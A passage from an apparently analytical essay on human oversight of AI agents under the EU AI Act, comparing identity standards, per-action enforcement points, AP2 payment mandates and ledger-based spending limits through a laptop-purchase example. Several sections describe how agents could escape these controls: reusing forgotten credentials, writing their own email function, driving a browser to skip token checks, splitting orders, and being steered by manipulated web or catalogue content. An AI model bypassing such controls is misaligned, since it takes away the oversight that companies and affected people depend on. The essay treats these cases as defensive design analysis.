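The rule translates well into a control requirement because the law specifies a number of people, an event and an order of events, all of which a computer can record. The control captures "competence" only as a role that the employer grants after training. It barely captures "verified", because software can record that two people pressed a button but not whether either of them compared the faces. Testing that would require planting false matches, much as the EDPS recommends inserting artificial errors. The rule is still worth having because it reliably prevents one person from acting alone.

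### Interpreting the output correctly

The first two steps are easy to apply to point (c) of Article 14(4). It requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly with the tools available. The provider supplies the tools, and the deployer chooses and trains the overseers.

It is hard to choose a control that ensures a loan officer interprets a score correctly. If the screen shows a score of 62, the software could require the officer to open an explanation, hold a training certificate or type a reason before continuing. The officer could do all of this and still mistake a rank among applicants for a probability of repayment. The right reading also depends on the file, since the score may deserve less weight for someone with a short credit history. To check the officer's reading of each file, the software would need to produce a correct reading itself, and the bank would then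 have little need for the officer.

The published translations don't test whether overseers interpret outputs correctly. Buscemi and colleagues list an interpretability test under Article 13, on transparency, but it checks only whether the system explains its outputs in a form people can understand, for example by showing which inputs raised or lowered a score. Baum and colleagues' proposed agenda gives the overseer something to compare the output with, which helps but doesn't ensure that the comparison is correct. The DIN contents page lists support and training material under interpretation, but no test. Agents make correct interpretation harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls it naive to assume that overseers can follow an agent's relevant behaviour in real time.

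A bank could still test point (c) by giving its officers fifty old files with known outcomes, asking what each score means and whether they would depart from it, and counting the mistakes. It could use the results to decide who gets the reviewer role, and use access controls to keep everyone else from acting as a reviewer. The test would not show whether an officer read a current file correctly.

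### Sending every action to a reviewer

A company could require a person to approve every step its agents take. Kaptein and colleagues write that this would satisfy "the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". They are right about the purpose, because a group of agents can produce more requests than people can meaningfully review. The sequence of steps may also already contain a violation by the time a request arrives, and an attacker can lead an agent to the approval point through steps that each look innocent.

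A rule that sends every request to a person does not by itself satisfy the letter of Article 14, because the article requires effective oversight. The article also requires measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context, which such a rule ignores. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads the article as requiring a human who can override the system, not just one who is present. A deployer who overloaded one reviewer with hundreds of requests would also struggle to show that it provided the "necessary support" Article 26 requires. The provider might have a better defence if it had built a workable override and the deployer then overloaded the reviewer, but not if the provider had designed the system to send everything to one person.

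Reviewing every decision is sometimes justified. Baum and Laux hold that the role of overseer does not in itself require approving every decision, but Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm each biometric match before a deployer acts on it. That is reasonable because the reviewers have one well-defined question to answer and a match can lead to an arrest. Reviewing every step makes much less sense when an agent takes hundreds of steps to search for laptops.

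*AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that Article 14 requires oversight of agents to be chosen case by case, in proportion to the risk, and that no existing enforcement software does this. A rule that sends actions over 50,000 euros to a reviewer is a crude attempt at this. In many companies, an engineer will set that threshold in a configuration file. Whoever sets it decides which actions the reviewer sees, and so probably has more influence than the reviewer over whether the system complies.

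## The case for building on existing identity standards

A 50,000-euro threshold does little good if the system applying it cannot identify which agent placed an order, or for whom. Supporters of building on existing identity standards argue that an agent using an employee's login looks exactly like the employee, so nobody can restrict or revoke the agent's access without doing the same to the employee's. They also note that companies have used OAuth for over a decade to separate users from the apps that act for them, and know a good deal about how such systems fail. Companies would have to learn those lessons again with a new system built only for agents.

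South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, write that a service contacted by an agent should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent is acting for a specific human user, and that the agent has the permissions it needs for the action. They add that this need not differ much from how a calendar app gets access to a calendar.

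The OpenID Foundation, which maintains several login standards, published a fuller assessment, *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025). It finds that existing standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation's systems and the user is present while it works. They may fall short when the agent works unattended or crosses into another organisation's systems. The laptop purchase is a fair test of the approach because it crosses into the supplier's systems.

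### One grant, from login to order

Suppose the supplier has an online ordering service and has agreed to accept tokens from the company's sign-in service. The purchase then takes five steps.

1. The officer logs in. OAuth deals with permissions, so the login itself uses OpenID Connect, an extension that adds authentication. The sign-in service produces an ID token, a signed statement about who logged in.
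2. The officer sees a consent screen showing which agent wants access, to which supplier, for what and until when. The officer clicks "allow". South points out that a click of this kind is a clear, auditable grant, whereas an instruction to an agent may arrive as a long email thread or a photographed invoice that the agent has to interpret.
3. The agent proves its own identity. The sign-in service has sent it a one-time code, and the agent exchanges that code for a token by presenting a credential that belongs to the agent alone. OAuth 2.1, a draft revision of the standard, adds a protection called PKCE. The agent invents a secret before the login begins, sends only a scrambled version of it, and reveals the original when it collects the token. Anyone who intercepts the code lacks the secret and cannot redeem it.
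4. The sign-in service checks that the officer still holds the purchasing role, then signs an access token and issues it to the agent.
5. The agent sends its order with the token attached. The ordering service checks the signature, reads the fields, and accepts or refuses the order.

A simplified version of the token looks like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "company sign-in service",
  "sub":   "purchasing officer 417",
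  "act":   { "sub": "laptop agent 22" },
  "scope": "orders:create",
  "aud":   "supplier ordering service",
  "exp":   "7 December 2026, 15:00"
}
```

- **iss**, the issuer, is the service that signed the token. The supplier has to trust it already, which is why the two companies needed an agreement.
- **sub**, the subject, is the person. It usually holds an account number, so the supplier can tell one officer from another without learning anyone's name.
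- **act**, the actor, is the agent. Without this field the supplier would see only the officer, and the token would be a case of impersonation.
- **scope** is what the agent may do. This agent can create orders, but it cannot cancel them or change the delivery address on the account.
- **aud**, the audience, is the intended recipient. If a dishonest supplier forwarded the token to the company's payroll system, that system should reject it.
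- **exp** is the expiry time. Real tokens store it as a number of seconds since the start of 1970.

A plain scope is only a label, so it doesn't include the officer's 4,000-euro limit, and "orders:create" would cover a forklift as well as a laptop. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests fills much of the gap by letting a token carry structured details, such as a product type and a maximum price. But two orders of 3,000 euros would each fall under a 4,000-euro maximum but together exceed it. The token doesn't change after the sign-in service signs it, so another component has to keep the running total and check each order against it.

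South also recommends that services leave these decisions to a dedicated authorization server instead of each writing its own rules. Within a company, that gives administrators one place to set policy. It also spares employees from approving every tool an agent uses, because a general policy can cover the routine ones.

### The three credentials in the South proposal

South and colleagues would divide the information in that single token among three credentials.

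The first is the user's ID token, which OpenID Connect already produces at login. The second is an agent-ID token, which describes the agent. It holds at least a unique identifier, but could also include documentation, known limitations and the agent's relationships to other AI systems.

The third, the delegation token, is new. It authorises this agent to act for this user and refers to the other two tokens, for example by including a hash of each (a short fingerprint computed from the contents). It also contains any limits on scope and conditions for its validity, such as an expiry time or an address where services can check whether the user has revoked it. The user may add a summary of the agent's goal, which could help a service direct the agent to the right place.

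To set this up, the officer logs in to the sign-in service, registers the agent there and issues the delegation token. A vendor's software could register the agent in the background when the officer creates it. When the agent places an order, the supplier checks that the delegation token matches a valid user token and a valid agent token. The hashes prevent an attacker from attaching the officer's delegation to a different agent.

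In the ordinary flow, the sign-in service signs the access token, and the supplier relies on that service to confirm that the officer agreed. The South proposal differs mainly in having the officer sign the delegation, which provides evidence of consent that doesn't depend entirely on the company's server. South and colleagues want this signature to ensure that the user "knowingly granted" the privileges. That seems too strong, because the signature shows only that somebody used the officer's key. The officer's device would probably produce it after one click on a consent screen that the officer may not have read.

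The agent-ID token could do more for oversight than the signature. In an example from South and colleagues, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials, and the portal treats it as if it could do everything the physician can. The agent can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without a specialist's video assessment that is in the records. It attaches a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent's credentials had included this limitation, the portal could have flagged the video for a person to review. The example is hypothetical, and it assumes that the vendor describes the agent honestly and that the portal acts on the description. But it is a rare case in which an identity control would help someone who is affected by an agent but delegated nothing to it, here the patient.

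South and colleagues also consider replacing some of this with verifiable credentials, a standard for signed statements that the holder can present without going through a central login provider each time. The holder can also choose which statements to disclose, so the laptop agent could show the supplier its 4,000-euro limit and keep the officer's monthly budget private. But developers would have to rebuild the functions for renewing and revoking tokens, for which OpenID Connect already has well-tested software. South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical.

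The proposal relies mainly on limiting resources, meaning the data and services an agent can reach. Conventional software can enforce a rule that the agent may use only two approved suppliers and may not open the payroll database, but it can't enforce an instruction to buy sensible laptops. Turning such instructions into permissions is a separate problem. Even without solving it, limits on resources hold when an attacker tricks the language model. A tricked agent could still waste 4,000 euros at an approved supplier, but it couldn't read anyone's salary. This may be the best argument for the approach, since people have much more experience making access controls reliable than making language models reliable.

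### Giving the agent an identity of its own

In step 3 of the purchase, the agent presented its own credential. If an engineer supplies that credential by pasting a password into the agent's configuration file, anyone who can read the file can pose as the agent.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for giving identities to running software, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. When the laptop agent starts, SPIRE checks facts about it, such as which server it is on and which software package it came from. If these match an entry an administrator has made, SPIRE issues the agent a short-lived certificate and replaces it before it expires. Nobody has to give the agent a password, and a stolen certificate stops working once it expires.

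A SPIFFE identity identifies the software but does not describe its task. If forty officers share one running copy of the agent, they share one identity, and only the token shows which officer an order is for. In NIST's concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask whether details of an agent's identity should be fixed or last only as long as a task. An auditor would probably want a fixed identifier to follow one agent's record over a year and a temporary one to distinguish Tuesday's laptop order from Wednesday's.

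SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, automates the creation, updating and removal of accounts across many systems. It doesn't authenticate anyone or grant permissions, but it can help prevent the common failure of accounts staying active after their owners leave. If the purchasing officer leaves the company, SCIM can carry the change to every connected system, which then disables the officer's account. It can do the same for the officer's agents, provided the company has recorded who is responsible for each one. Without that record, an agent could keep placing orders for someone who no longer works there.

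Disabling an account may not cancel tokens the agent already holds. The supplier can check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the company, so it may accept the token until it expires. If tokens last fifteen minutes, the agent can use one for at most fifteen minutes after the account is disabled. A task that takes all day then requires a series of new tokens, and the company can refuse each renewal.

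### Tying a token to a key

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. Agents carry tokens between many tools, and NIST warns in its August post on agent identity that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief who finds the laptop agent's token could place orders until it expires.

A protocol called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, closes most of that gap. The agent creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which others can use to check its signatures. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key, and the sign-in service puts a fingerprint of that key in the token. For every later request, the agent signs a short statement containing the address it is contacting, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The supplier checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint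 in the token. Someone who copied the token from a log cannot sign these statements without the private key.

The protection fails if the thief takes over the machine where the agent runs, because the thief can then use the private key too. It also doesn't stop an agent from following malicious instructions hidden in a web page and using its own key to place the wrong order.

### NIST's programme

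NIST wants to demonstrate this approach with real products. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial technology and publishes instructions so that others can copy them. Booth and colleagues proposed such a project for agents in February 2026.

One of their questions, how to bind an agent's identity to a human's to support "human-in-the-loop" authorizations, bears directly on oversight. The OAuth flow above records the officer's consent at the start. Suppose an hour later the agent asks permission to buy a more expensive model, and somebody taps "yes" on a phone. The company needs to know that the officer was the one who tapped, and that the tap approved this agent's request, not a similar one from another agent. A token issued an hour earlier can't establish either fact.

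The proposal concentrates on agents inside organisations, where administrators can see both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues might cover external agents from untrusted sources in later work. The project would therefore cover the company's side of the laptop purchase but leave out much of the supplier's, because a supplier also gets orders from agents it has never dealt with.

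Some of the roughly 600 responses were enthusiastic. The Digital Chamber, a blockchain trade association, urged NIST to extend mature standards rather than replace them. It also warned that consumer and government uses carry risks that frameworks designed for enterprises may miss. Khoury and Cerda, in *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, strongly supported the focus on applying existing standards. Pindrop sells security technology, so its support is better evidence that products will be available than that those products will make agents easier to oversee.

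Since then, NIST's output has mostly been guidance. In August, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo described bad habits in using agents and pointed to a draft on protecting tokens. NIST (2026) published the final version on 15 September. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), it recommends how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. Booth and three colleagues published the second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October.

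The project's new name may confuse readers looking for the centre's summary of the comments. NCCoE's project page is titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of the February paper's "AI", but the subject is the same. In the programme for a conference talk on 10 November, Galluzzo still described the demonstration project as planned. NIST therefore has a well-developed argument for existing standards but has not published an example of an agent system that uses them.

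### Shared passwords and static keys

The main objection is that many organisations don't use these standards for their agents. In NIST's August post, Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge this. Besides the lending of passwords, they describe long-lived API keys (fixed codes that software presents to another service), which are often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. Such a key gives broad access to the service, with no finer control over what the agent does there. They add that moving to modern systems doesn't automatically fix this, because old technology, poor set-up and gradual accumulation allow broad permissions tied to job roles to persist. The post shows that specialists know these habits well, but it gives no figures on how many organisations have them. The danger also depends on what the key gives access to, so a static key for a weather service is a much smaller problem than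 one for a bank account.

The OpenID Foundation (2026), answering a separate NIST request about agent security, also described a gap between what people expect of agent identity and what developers have implemented. In August, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), the intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the US government did not yet have a unified system across agencies for establishing AI agents' identities.

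Developers of agent technology have repeated old mistakes. South reports that the Model Context Protocol, the most widely adopted standard for connecting agents to tools, initially had no authentication. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1. They also let any program register itself automatically and receive credentials, which made connecting easy but produced large numbers of anonymous clients.

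Fisher and Galluzzo reply that the identity profession has fought these failures for decades and knows what to do about them.

| Practice | Known remedy | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the officer's password | A token that identifies the officer and the agent separately | Consumer services may not be able to tell an agent from its user |
| A static key sits in a configuration file | Short-lived tokens, tied to a key and a single recipient | Someone has to find and replace the old keys |
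| The agent has all the access that comes with a job role | Detailed permissions for each task | Someone has to predict what the task will need |
| The agent runs under the officer's own account on a laptop | A sandbox, a sealed-off area with only the files and tools it needs | Administrators find it hard to keep track of agents on individual machines |

The reply shows that better practice is possible, but it doesn't explain why people would adopt it after ignoring similar advice for years. In a comment under the NIST post, a contributor from Atsign, which makes a competing product, wrote that each bad habit was the fastest way to get an agent working "on a Friday afternoon", and that guidance would not fix that. Fisher and Galluzzo concede much of the point for consumers, writing that the secure path must also be the easy one. The same is probably true inside companies, where an employee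 who has to wait two weeks for an agent account will be tempted to lend the agent a password.

Agents also make the old failures more dangerous. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent with tightly limited permissions may still find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Most employees who found an old administrator password in a shared folder would leave it alone, but an agent trying every route to its goal might use it. A company can therefore set up the laptop agent correctly and still be exposed by a key left in an old file.

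Some of the problems South lists are newer, and the remedies in the table don't solve them. If an agent operates the officer's web browser by clicking buttons, it bypasses the controls that depend on tokens. The supplier sees an ordinary order from a logged-in customer. The company could forbid this and buy only through ordering services that accept tokens, but many suppliers don't offer them. South also reports that no popular protocol supports an agent working for a team, whose members may have different permissions. If an agent in a group chat buys laptops after three people have discussed them, it isn't obvious whose account belongs in the "sub" field.

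### How much of the eight demands this covers

Identity standards help most with the record-keeping requirement. The supplier's log can record that agent 22 placed an order for officer 417 under a permission that expired at 15:00. Neither company's log covers everything, but South and colleagues suggest putting logging addresses in the delegation token so that services can report what the agent did. The record includes the officer's 4,000-euro limit only if someone put it in the token.

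Existing identity standards also help identify a named person, the delegator. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign someone to oversee them, and this may be a different person, such as a finance manager. A company could register that manager as the agent's overseer, but it would have to add this information to the standard token. The manager's account may also need identity proofing.

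Identity standards cover only part of the power to stop, because revocation doesn't determine what happens to an order the agent has already placed. New orders may also continue until the old token expires or the supplier learns of the revocation. The standards support the power to override even less. The officer can refuse at the consent screen, but nothing in the token can reverse an order once the supplier has accepted it.

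To support the officer's authority, the sign-in service can check that the officer holds a purchasing role and restrict who may withdraw the agent's access. Managers have to address whether an overseer feels free to halt a profitable system. These standards do not cover the overseer's competence, understanding or time. A consent screen usefully shows the officer what the agent will be allowed to do, but it appears before the agent has chosen a laptop or a price.

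The benefit to the loan applicant is small. A bank that adopted every standard in this section would know which officer had used the scoring software and when. That could help the applicant contest the refusal, but it wouldn't show whether the officer had considered the application.

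## The case for checking authority at every action

The officer in the laptop example grants the agent its authority before the agent has looked at any laptops. Critics of relying on that initial grant argue that it will be either too broad or too narrow, because nobody yet knows what the agent will need to do. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that an agent may find a new resource or switch tools only after reading earlier results. Two routes to the same goal can involve different data and services, so permission for one might not cover the other. A grant that covers every possible route will also permit many actions the officer never wanted.

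Surapani and colleagues consider advance approval of a whole tool weaker than an ordinary broad OAuth consent, because nobody knows yet which calls will follow. Someone who connects a scheduling app to a calendar at least knows roughly what the app will do. They instead propose complete mediation, an old security principle under which software checks every access when it happens, regardless of earlier approval.

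Some violations arise only from a sequence of steps. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that reads a database and then emails someone outside the company. Each step may be harmless alone, but together they could leak the data. Ordinary access control usually can't block email only when the agent has just read confidential records. It could remove the agent's email access altogether, but that would also stop the agent from writing to suppliers.

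### What the enforcement point checks

An enforcement point is the component that checks each action against policy before the action takes effect. It is conventional software outside the language model, and it can allow an action, refuse it or hold it for a person. According to Surapani and colleagues, it needs to know:

- the chain of principals, meaning the people and programs through which the authority has passed;
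- the operation, such as creating an order;
- the target, here a particular supplier's ordering service;
- the arguments, such as the product, price and delivery address;
- the delegated scope, which is what the officer allowed for this task;
- the context, including the time, whether the task is still open and what the agent has already done.

They add a record of where the content behind the request came from, which is most useful when an outsider is trying to manipulate the agent.

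Suppose the officer's grant covers laptops from approved suppliers, with one-off payments totalling at most 4,000 euros. The agent proposes two orders in one morning.

| | Order at 10:14 | Order at 10:40 |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Officer 417, through agent 22 | Officer 417, through agent 22 |
| Operation | Create an order | Create an order |
| Target | Approved supplier | Approved supplier |
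| Arguments | Two laptops, 1,900 euros | One laptop, 1,700 euros now, plus support at 25 euros a month for two years |
| Scope | Laptops, one-off payments, 4,000 euros in total | Laptops, one-off payments, 4,000 euros in total |
| Context | Task open, nothing spent | Task open, 1,900 euros spent |
| Result | Allowed | Refused because of the monthly charge |

A check of only the token and the price due that day would let both orders through. In the 10:40 order, the agent has accepted a discount for customers who take a support contract, which the officer could hardly have predicted. The enforcement point finds a monthly charge in the arguments and refuses the order before it reaches the supplier. With the 600 euros of support included, the total would also have been 4,200 euros. The refusal includes the reason, so the agent can order the laptop without the contract or ask the officer.

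The check is only as reliable as the facts it uses. The company's directory can supply the officer's current role, and a ledger can supply the amount spent. But if the agent fills in a field such as "purpose", the decision depends on the model that the check is supposed to control.

Checking each action also makes it quicker to stop an agent. If the officer withdrew the agent's authority, an enforcement point that looked up the state of the task would refuse the next order, even if the agent's token had not expired.

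Surapani and colleagues compare six positions for the enforcement point and find that moving the check from the model towards the resource makes it harder to avoid but leaves it with less information about the task. A check in the agent's own software can use the officer's request and the whole history of the task, but it does nothing if the agent reaches the ordering service another way. A wrapper around the ordering tool can reliably read the price and delivery address, but not what led the agent to choose them. The supplier's check covers every order the supplier receives, but it can use only the information in the token and the customer's previous purchases. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using several checks together, which is sensible but means more software to maintain.

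### Narrower grants and single-use approvals

An enforcement point can only compare an order with limits that someone has put into a form software can read. Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension for structured details, could express the officer's limits like this:

```
{
  "type":      "equipment_order",
  "actions":   ["create"],
  "locations": ["supplier ordering service"],
  "product":   "laptop",
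  "payment":   "one-off",
  "max_total": "4000.00 EUR"
}
```

The receiving service uses the "type" field to determine how to interpret the other fields. The sign-in service can show the same details on the consent screen, so the officer agrees to a maximum price instead of a vague permission to create orders. However, the company and the supplier first have to agree on what an "equipment_order" is and whether "max_total" includes tax and delivery. Surapani and colleagues find that no standard supplies this shared vocabulary or a way to translate an everyday request into it.

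The narrowest grant covers a single transaction. Software writes out the whole transaction in a fixed format and computes its hash, and the person's approval includes that hash. Before carrying out the order, the receiving service recomputes the hash from the order it received. If anyone has changed the price, the quantity or the bank account, the two hashes differ and the approval doesn't apply. The format has to be fixed because "1900.00" and "1.900,00" produce different hashes, even though a German buyer would read them as the same amount.

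A hash doesn't prevent an agent from submitting the same approved order three times, so the approval must also be single-use. The service records each approval it accepts and rejects any later attempt to use it.

### The Agent Payments Protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard for agents that buy things. Work on it will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the rules of the current version, which dates from April 2026.

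AP2 relies on signed authorizations called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the user agreed to buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what the user agreed to pay. Both contain the hash of the same checkout, which the merchant has signed, so nobody can attach the payment to a different basket. If the officer is present, the laptop purchase works like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the supplier signs a checkout listing the items and the total.
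2. The agent requests approval through a "trusted surface", a screen that AP2 does not allow a language model to operate.
3. The officer reads the details and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The sample screen on AP2's *Agent Authorization* page shows a merchant's name, one Adult Holland Lop rabbit and a total of 150 dollars.
4. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a payment token.
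6. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed. Its payment processor confirms that the payment token belongs to that checkout before taking the money.

For unattended tasks, the officer signs "open" mandates, which contain the agent's public key and limits on, for example, merchants, items and amounts. When the agent has found suitable laptops, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that checkout. The supplier and the credential provider check the closed mandates against the officer's limits. AP2 requires them to use deterministic code for this check, even if a language model handles the rest of their communication. If the supplier can't tell whether an order meets the limits, it can return an "unresolved_constraint" error, which brings the officer back to approve the final order.

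AP2 is therefore close to what supporters of per-action checks want, at least for purchases. It doesn't control what the agent reads or whom it emails.

Researchers have found weaknesses in both versions. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) reported that the original specification didn't require services to reject a second use of a still-valid mandate, or to confirm the intended payee when requests passed through a shared payment processor. The April version added defences against such reuse.

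Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, then analysed the April version. No complete public deployment was available, so they built a testbed covering five ways of arranging the agents and their tools. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high-severity in at least one arrangement. Their five demonstration attacks covered all eight, and they presented mitigations. They assumed that attackers could not forge signatures and that implementers followed AP2's cryptographic rules. An attacker could still alter the catalogue data or messages that shaped an order before anyone signed it, producing a valid mandate for the wrong purchase. The demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but a testbed can't show how often they would succeed against real shops, or how many honest orders the checks would wrongly refuse.

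### Three orders of 1,900 euros

Suppose the agent splits the laptop purchase into three orders of 1,900 euros each. Every order passes the company's 5,000-euro check, and each is below the task limit of 4,000 euros, but together they cost 5,700 euros. Single-use approvals don't help, because these are three different transactions. The enforcement point needs a running total. It should accept an order of amount *a* only if

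a ≤ min(P, T − U, M − V)

where P is the limit per order (5,000 euros), T is the task limit (4,000) and M is the officer's monthly limit (20,000). U is the amount already committed to this task, and V is the amount already committed this month. If the officer has bought nothing else this month, the calculation is as follows.

| Order | Left for the task | Left for the month | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
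| First, 1,900 euros | 4,000 | 20,000 | Allowed |
| Second, 1,900 euros | 2,100 | 18,100 | Allowed |
| Third, 1,900 euros | 200 | 16,200 | Refused |

The total must also stay correct when orders arrive together. If the agent sends all three orders at once, and the software reads the total before recording any of them, each check shows 4,000 euros available and all three orders pass. The ledger must therefore check the total and reserve the money in one step that no other request can interrupt.

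Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a payment protocol that works this way. In their example, two 4,000-dollar payments arrive simultaneously when an agent has 5,000 dollars of its monthly allowance left. The ledger handles them one at a time, reserves money for one and refuses the other. A payment under the protocol goes through these stages:

1. The agent proposes a payment, and the system computes a hash covering details such as the payer, payee, destination account, amount, currency and fees, plus a number that makes each payment unique.
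2. The system checks that the agent's delegated authority is still valid and covers this payment.
3. The ledger reserves the money.
4. If the payment needs a person's approval, that person approves the exact hash, and the system checks the authority again.
5. The system issues a credential that lasts for seconds or minutes, covers only that payment and works once.
6. The software that connects to the bank or card network computes the hash again from the instruction it is about to send. If the hashes match, it uses up the credential and submits the payment.

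If the connection times out after step 6, the payment may or may not have gone through. The protocol requires the software to find out before submitting anything again, because a retry could pay the supplier twice. Releasing the reserved money too early would be just as risky, since another order could then spend it.

Five executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, wrote the paper. It is a specification without experiments, so it doesn't show how the system performs under heavy traffic. The reservation step, though, is a routine database technique and probably the least speculative part of the design.

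Whoever keeps the ledger has to know about all the orders. If the three laptop orders go to three suppliers, none of the suppliers can work out the total, but the company or its payment provider can. AP2's *Payment Mandate* page describes an "amount range" that limits each payment and a separate "budget" that limits the total when an agent reuses a mandate. An officer who set only an amount range of up to 4,000 euros would not stop any of the three orders.

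AP2 also makes the agent responsible for part of this control. The agent must not use overlapping mandates unless it has been notified that the earlier attempt failed. This is odd, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. Aviv and colleagues instead want the services that verify mandates to reject repeats and enforce cumulative limits. The credential provider seems best placed to do this when one provider handles all the payments.

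### Why cumulative limits remain unsolved

In their September 2026 review, Surapani and colleagues name cumulative limits and enforcement at the moment of action as the two principal unresolved gaps. A ledger can enforce a cumulative spending limit by blocking the third laptop order, but their requirement also covers information that an agent gathers from several permitted sources and combines into something that nobody authorised it to know.

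Suppose the laptop agent is allowed to read the staff directory, the schedule of equipment returns and managers' calendars. Each lookup is reasonable for someone buying laptops, but together they might reveal who is about to lose their job. Software can subtract 1,900 euros from an allowance, but there is no comparable unit for what an agent has learned. Counting lookups would not provide one, because a harmful inference might take two or two hundred.

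The review rated ten families of mechanisms against its seven requirements. Cumulative limits were the only requirement that no family covered substantially; eight families provided no coverage and two provided partial coverage. The review found no mechanism that limits an agent's cumulative use of information according to what its task requires. Two authors rated the families independently and then resolved their differences, so the ratings are informed judgments about the literature, not test results.

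Some systems offer a partial solution. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents keeps a session's history and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on actions one at a time and that the restrictions are adequate. Someone therefore has to recognise in advance that combining a directory, a returns schedule and a calendar is dangerous.

### Which actions go back to a person

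Supporters of per-action checks want a person to approve only some actions. Surapani and colleagues propose three tiers. Low-risk reads proceed with a narrow token and a log entry, and medium-risk operations need a check by the receiving service. External messages, payments, deletions, permission changes and software deployments need a person's approval. The agent could browse laptops without asking the officer, but would need the officer's approval for every order.

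Blackburn and colleagues are more permissive. In their example, an agent pays a routine 3,800-dollar invoice from an established vendor without involving anyone. A human must approve the payment if the payee is new, the bank account has changed, the amount is higher or the payment method is irreversible, and a 50,000-dollar payment to a new vendor needs two approvers. Their protocol also has three risk tiers, but these determine how thoroughly the system checks a payment, not whether the payment goes through.

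For the laptop purchase, the more permissive approach seems better. The officer has already set the total and the ledger enforces it, so approving each order separately would mostly teach the officer to click without reading. Requiring a person to approve every payment makes more sense if there is no reliable ledger or if a mistake could not be undone.

Two of the protocol's rules prevent approvals from weakening the limits. The approver must have authority for that payment, so an officer with a 5,000-euro limit can't approve a 6,000-euro order. Approving an exceptional order doesn't change the agent's own limits for the next one. The company still has to establish that the right person approved the order.

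A bank could use the same mechanism to hold every loan refusal until an officer releases it, though the release alone wouldn't show that the officer had considered the file.

### Delay, policy writing and bypasses

One objection is delay, since an agent that takes hundreds of steps has to wait for hundreds of checks. Simple checks may not add much. If each took 20 milliseconds, 500 would add ten seconds to the task. Checks that contact another organisation or wait for a shared ledger could take much longer, and Surapani and colleagues still list checking every call at an acceptable speed as an open problem. They also report that every call by an agent on Amazon's Bedrock Agents platform already passes through Amazon's permission system. This is good evidence that a basic check is practical, although that check doesn't consider which person wanted the action or for what task.

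Blackburn and colleagues would reduce the delay by checking a recent stored copy of the agent's authority status for low-risk payments and looking up the live status for high-risk ones. However, the agent could then make a low-risk payment shortly after someone had withdrawn its authority.

The burden of writing policies is harder to dismiss. Someone has to specify which suppliers, products, prices and combinations of actions are acceptable, and small mistakes can be serious. AP2's page defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but its example uses 100.50. A company that entered 4000 to mean 4,000 euros would get a limit of 40 euros. It would be more serious if the company correctly entered 400000 and a supplier's software read the figure as euros, because the limit would then be 400,000 euros.

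Zhou and Zhang survey systems that reduce the work of writing rules by deriving them from a task description, an agent's plan or a user's past choices. These systems may save a lot of effort, but if a language model writes the rules, any misinterpretation becomes part of the policy. A more cautious approach is to write detailed rules only for the few tools that can spend money, delete data or contact outsiders. Overly strict rules also block legitimate work, so Surapani and colleagues want researchers to measure wrongful refusals and the effort of writing policies as well as the attacks prevented.

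The most serious objection is that some actions never reach the enforcement point. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent able to write code could create its own function for sending email and bypass the controlled email tool. Similarly, an agent that operates the officer's browser can bypass a check on the ordering tool.

One response is to keep the means of acting away from the agent. Under the ChainIT protocol, the agent can propose payments but does not have unrestricted access to the bank account's credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe a similar design called SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials and performs only the exact operation the user approved. They also describe ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's web requests, so it covers agents that click through websites.

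Another reply is to have the receiving service refuse any action that arrives without proof of authority. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* page, part of a companion standard for online shopping, says that once a merchant and a shopping platform have both activated the extension, the merchant must not complete a checkout that lacks a mandate. An agent that bypassed a check inside its own company would still need a mandate to buy from that merchant.

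These replies work only where companies and suppliers have adopted the controls. An agent that finds the company's card number in an old file can still use it at an ordinary web shop. Blackburn and colleagues acknowledge that existing payment systems don't universally accept their credentials. Card payments may eventually carry some of the missing information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a standards body for card payments, is developing a way for those involved in a payment to learn what a consumer authorised an agent to do. Merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely exchange that information today.

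## The case for proving which person approved

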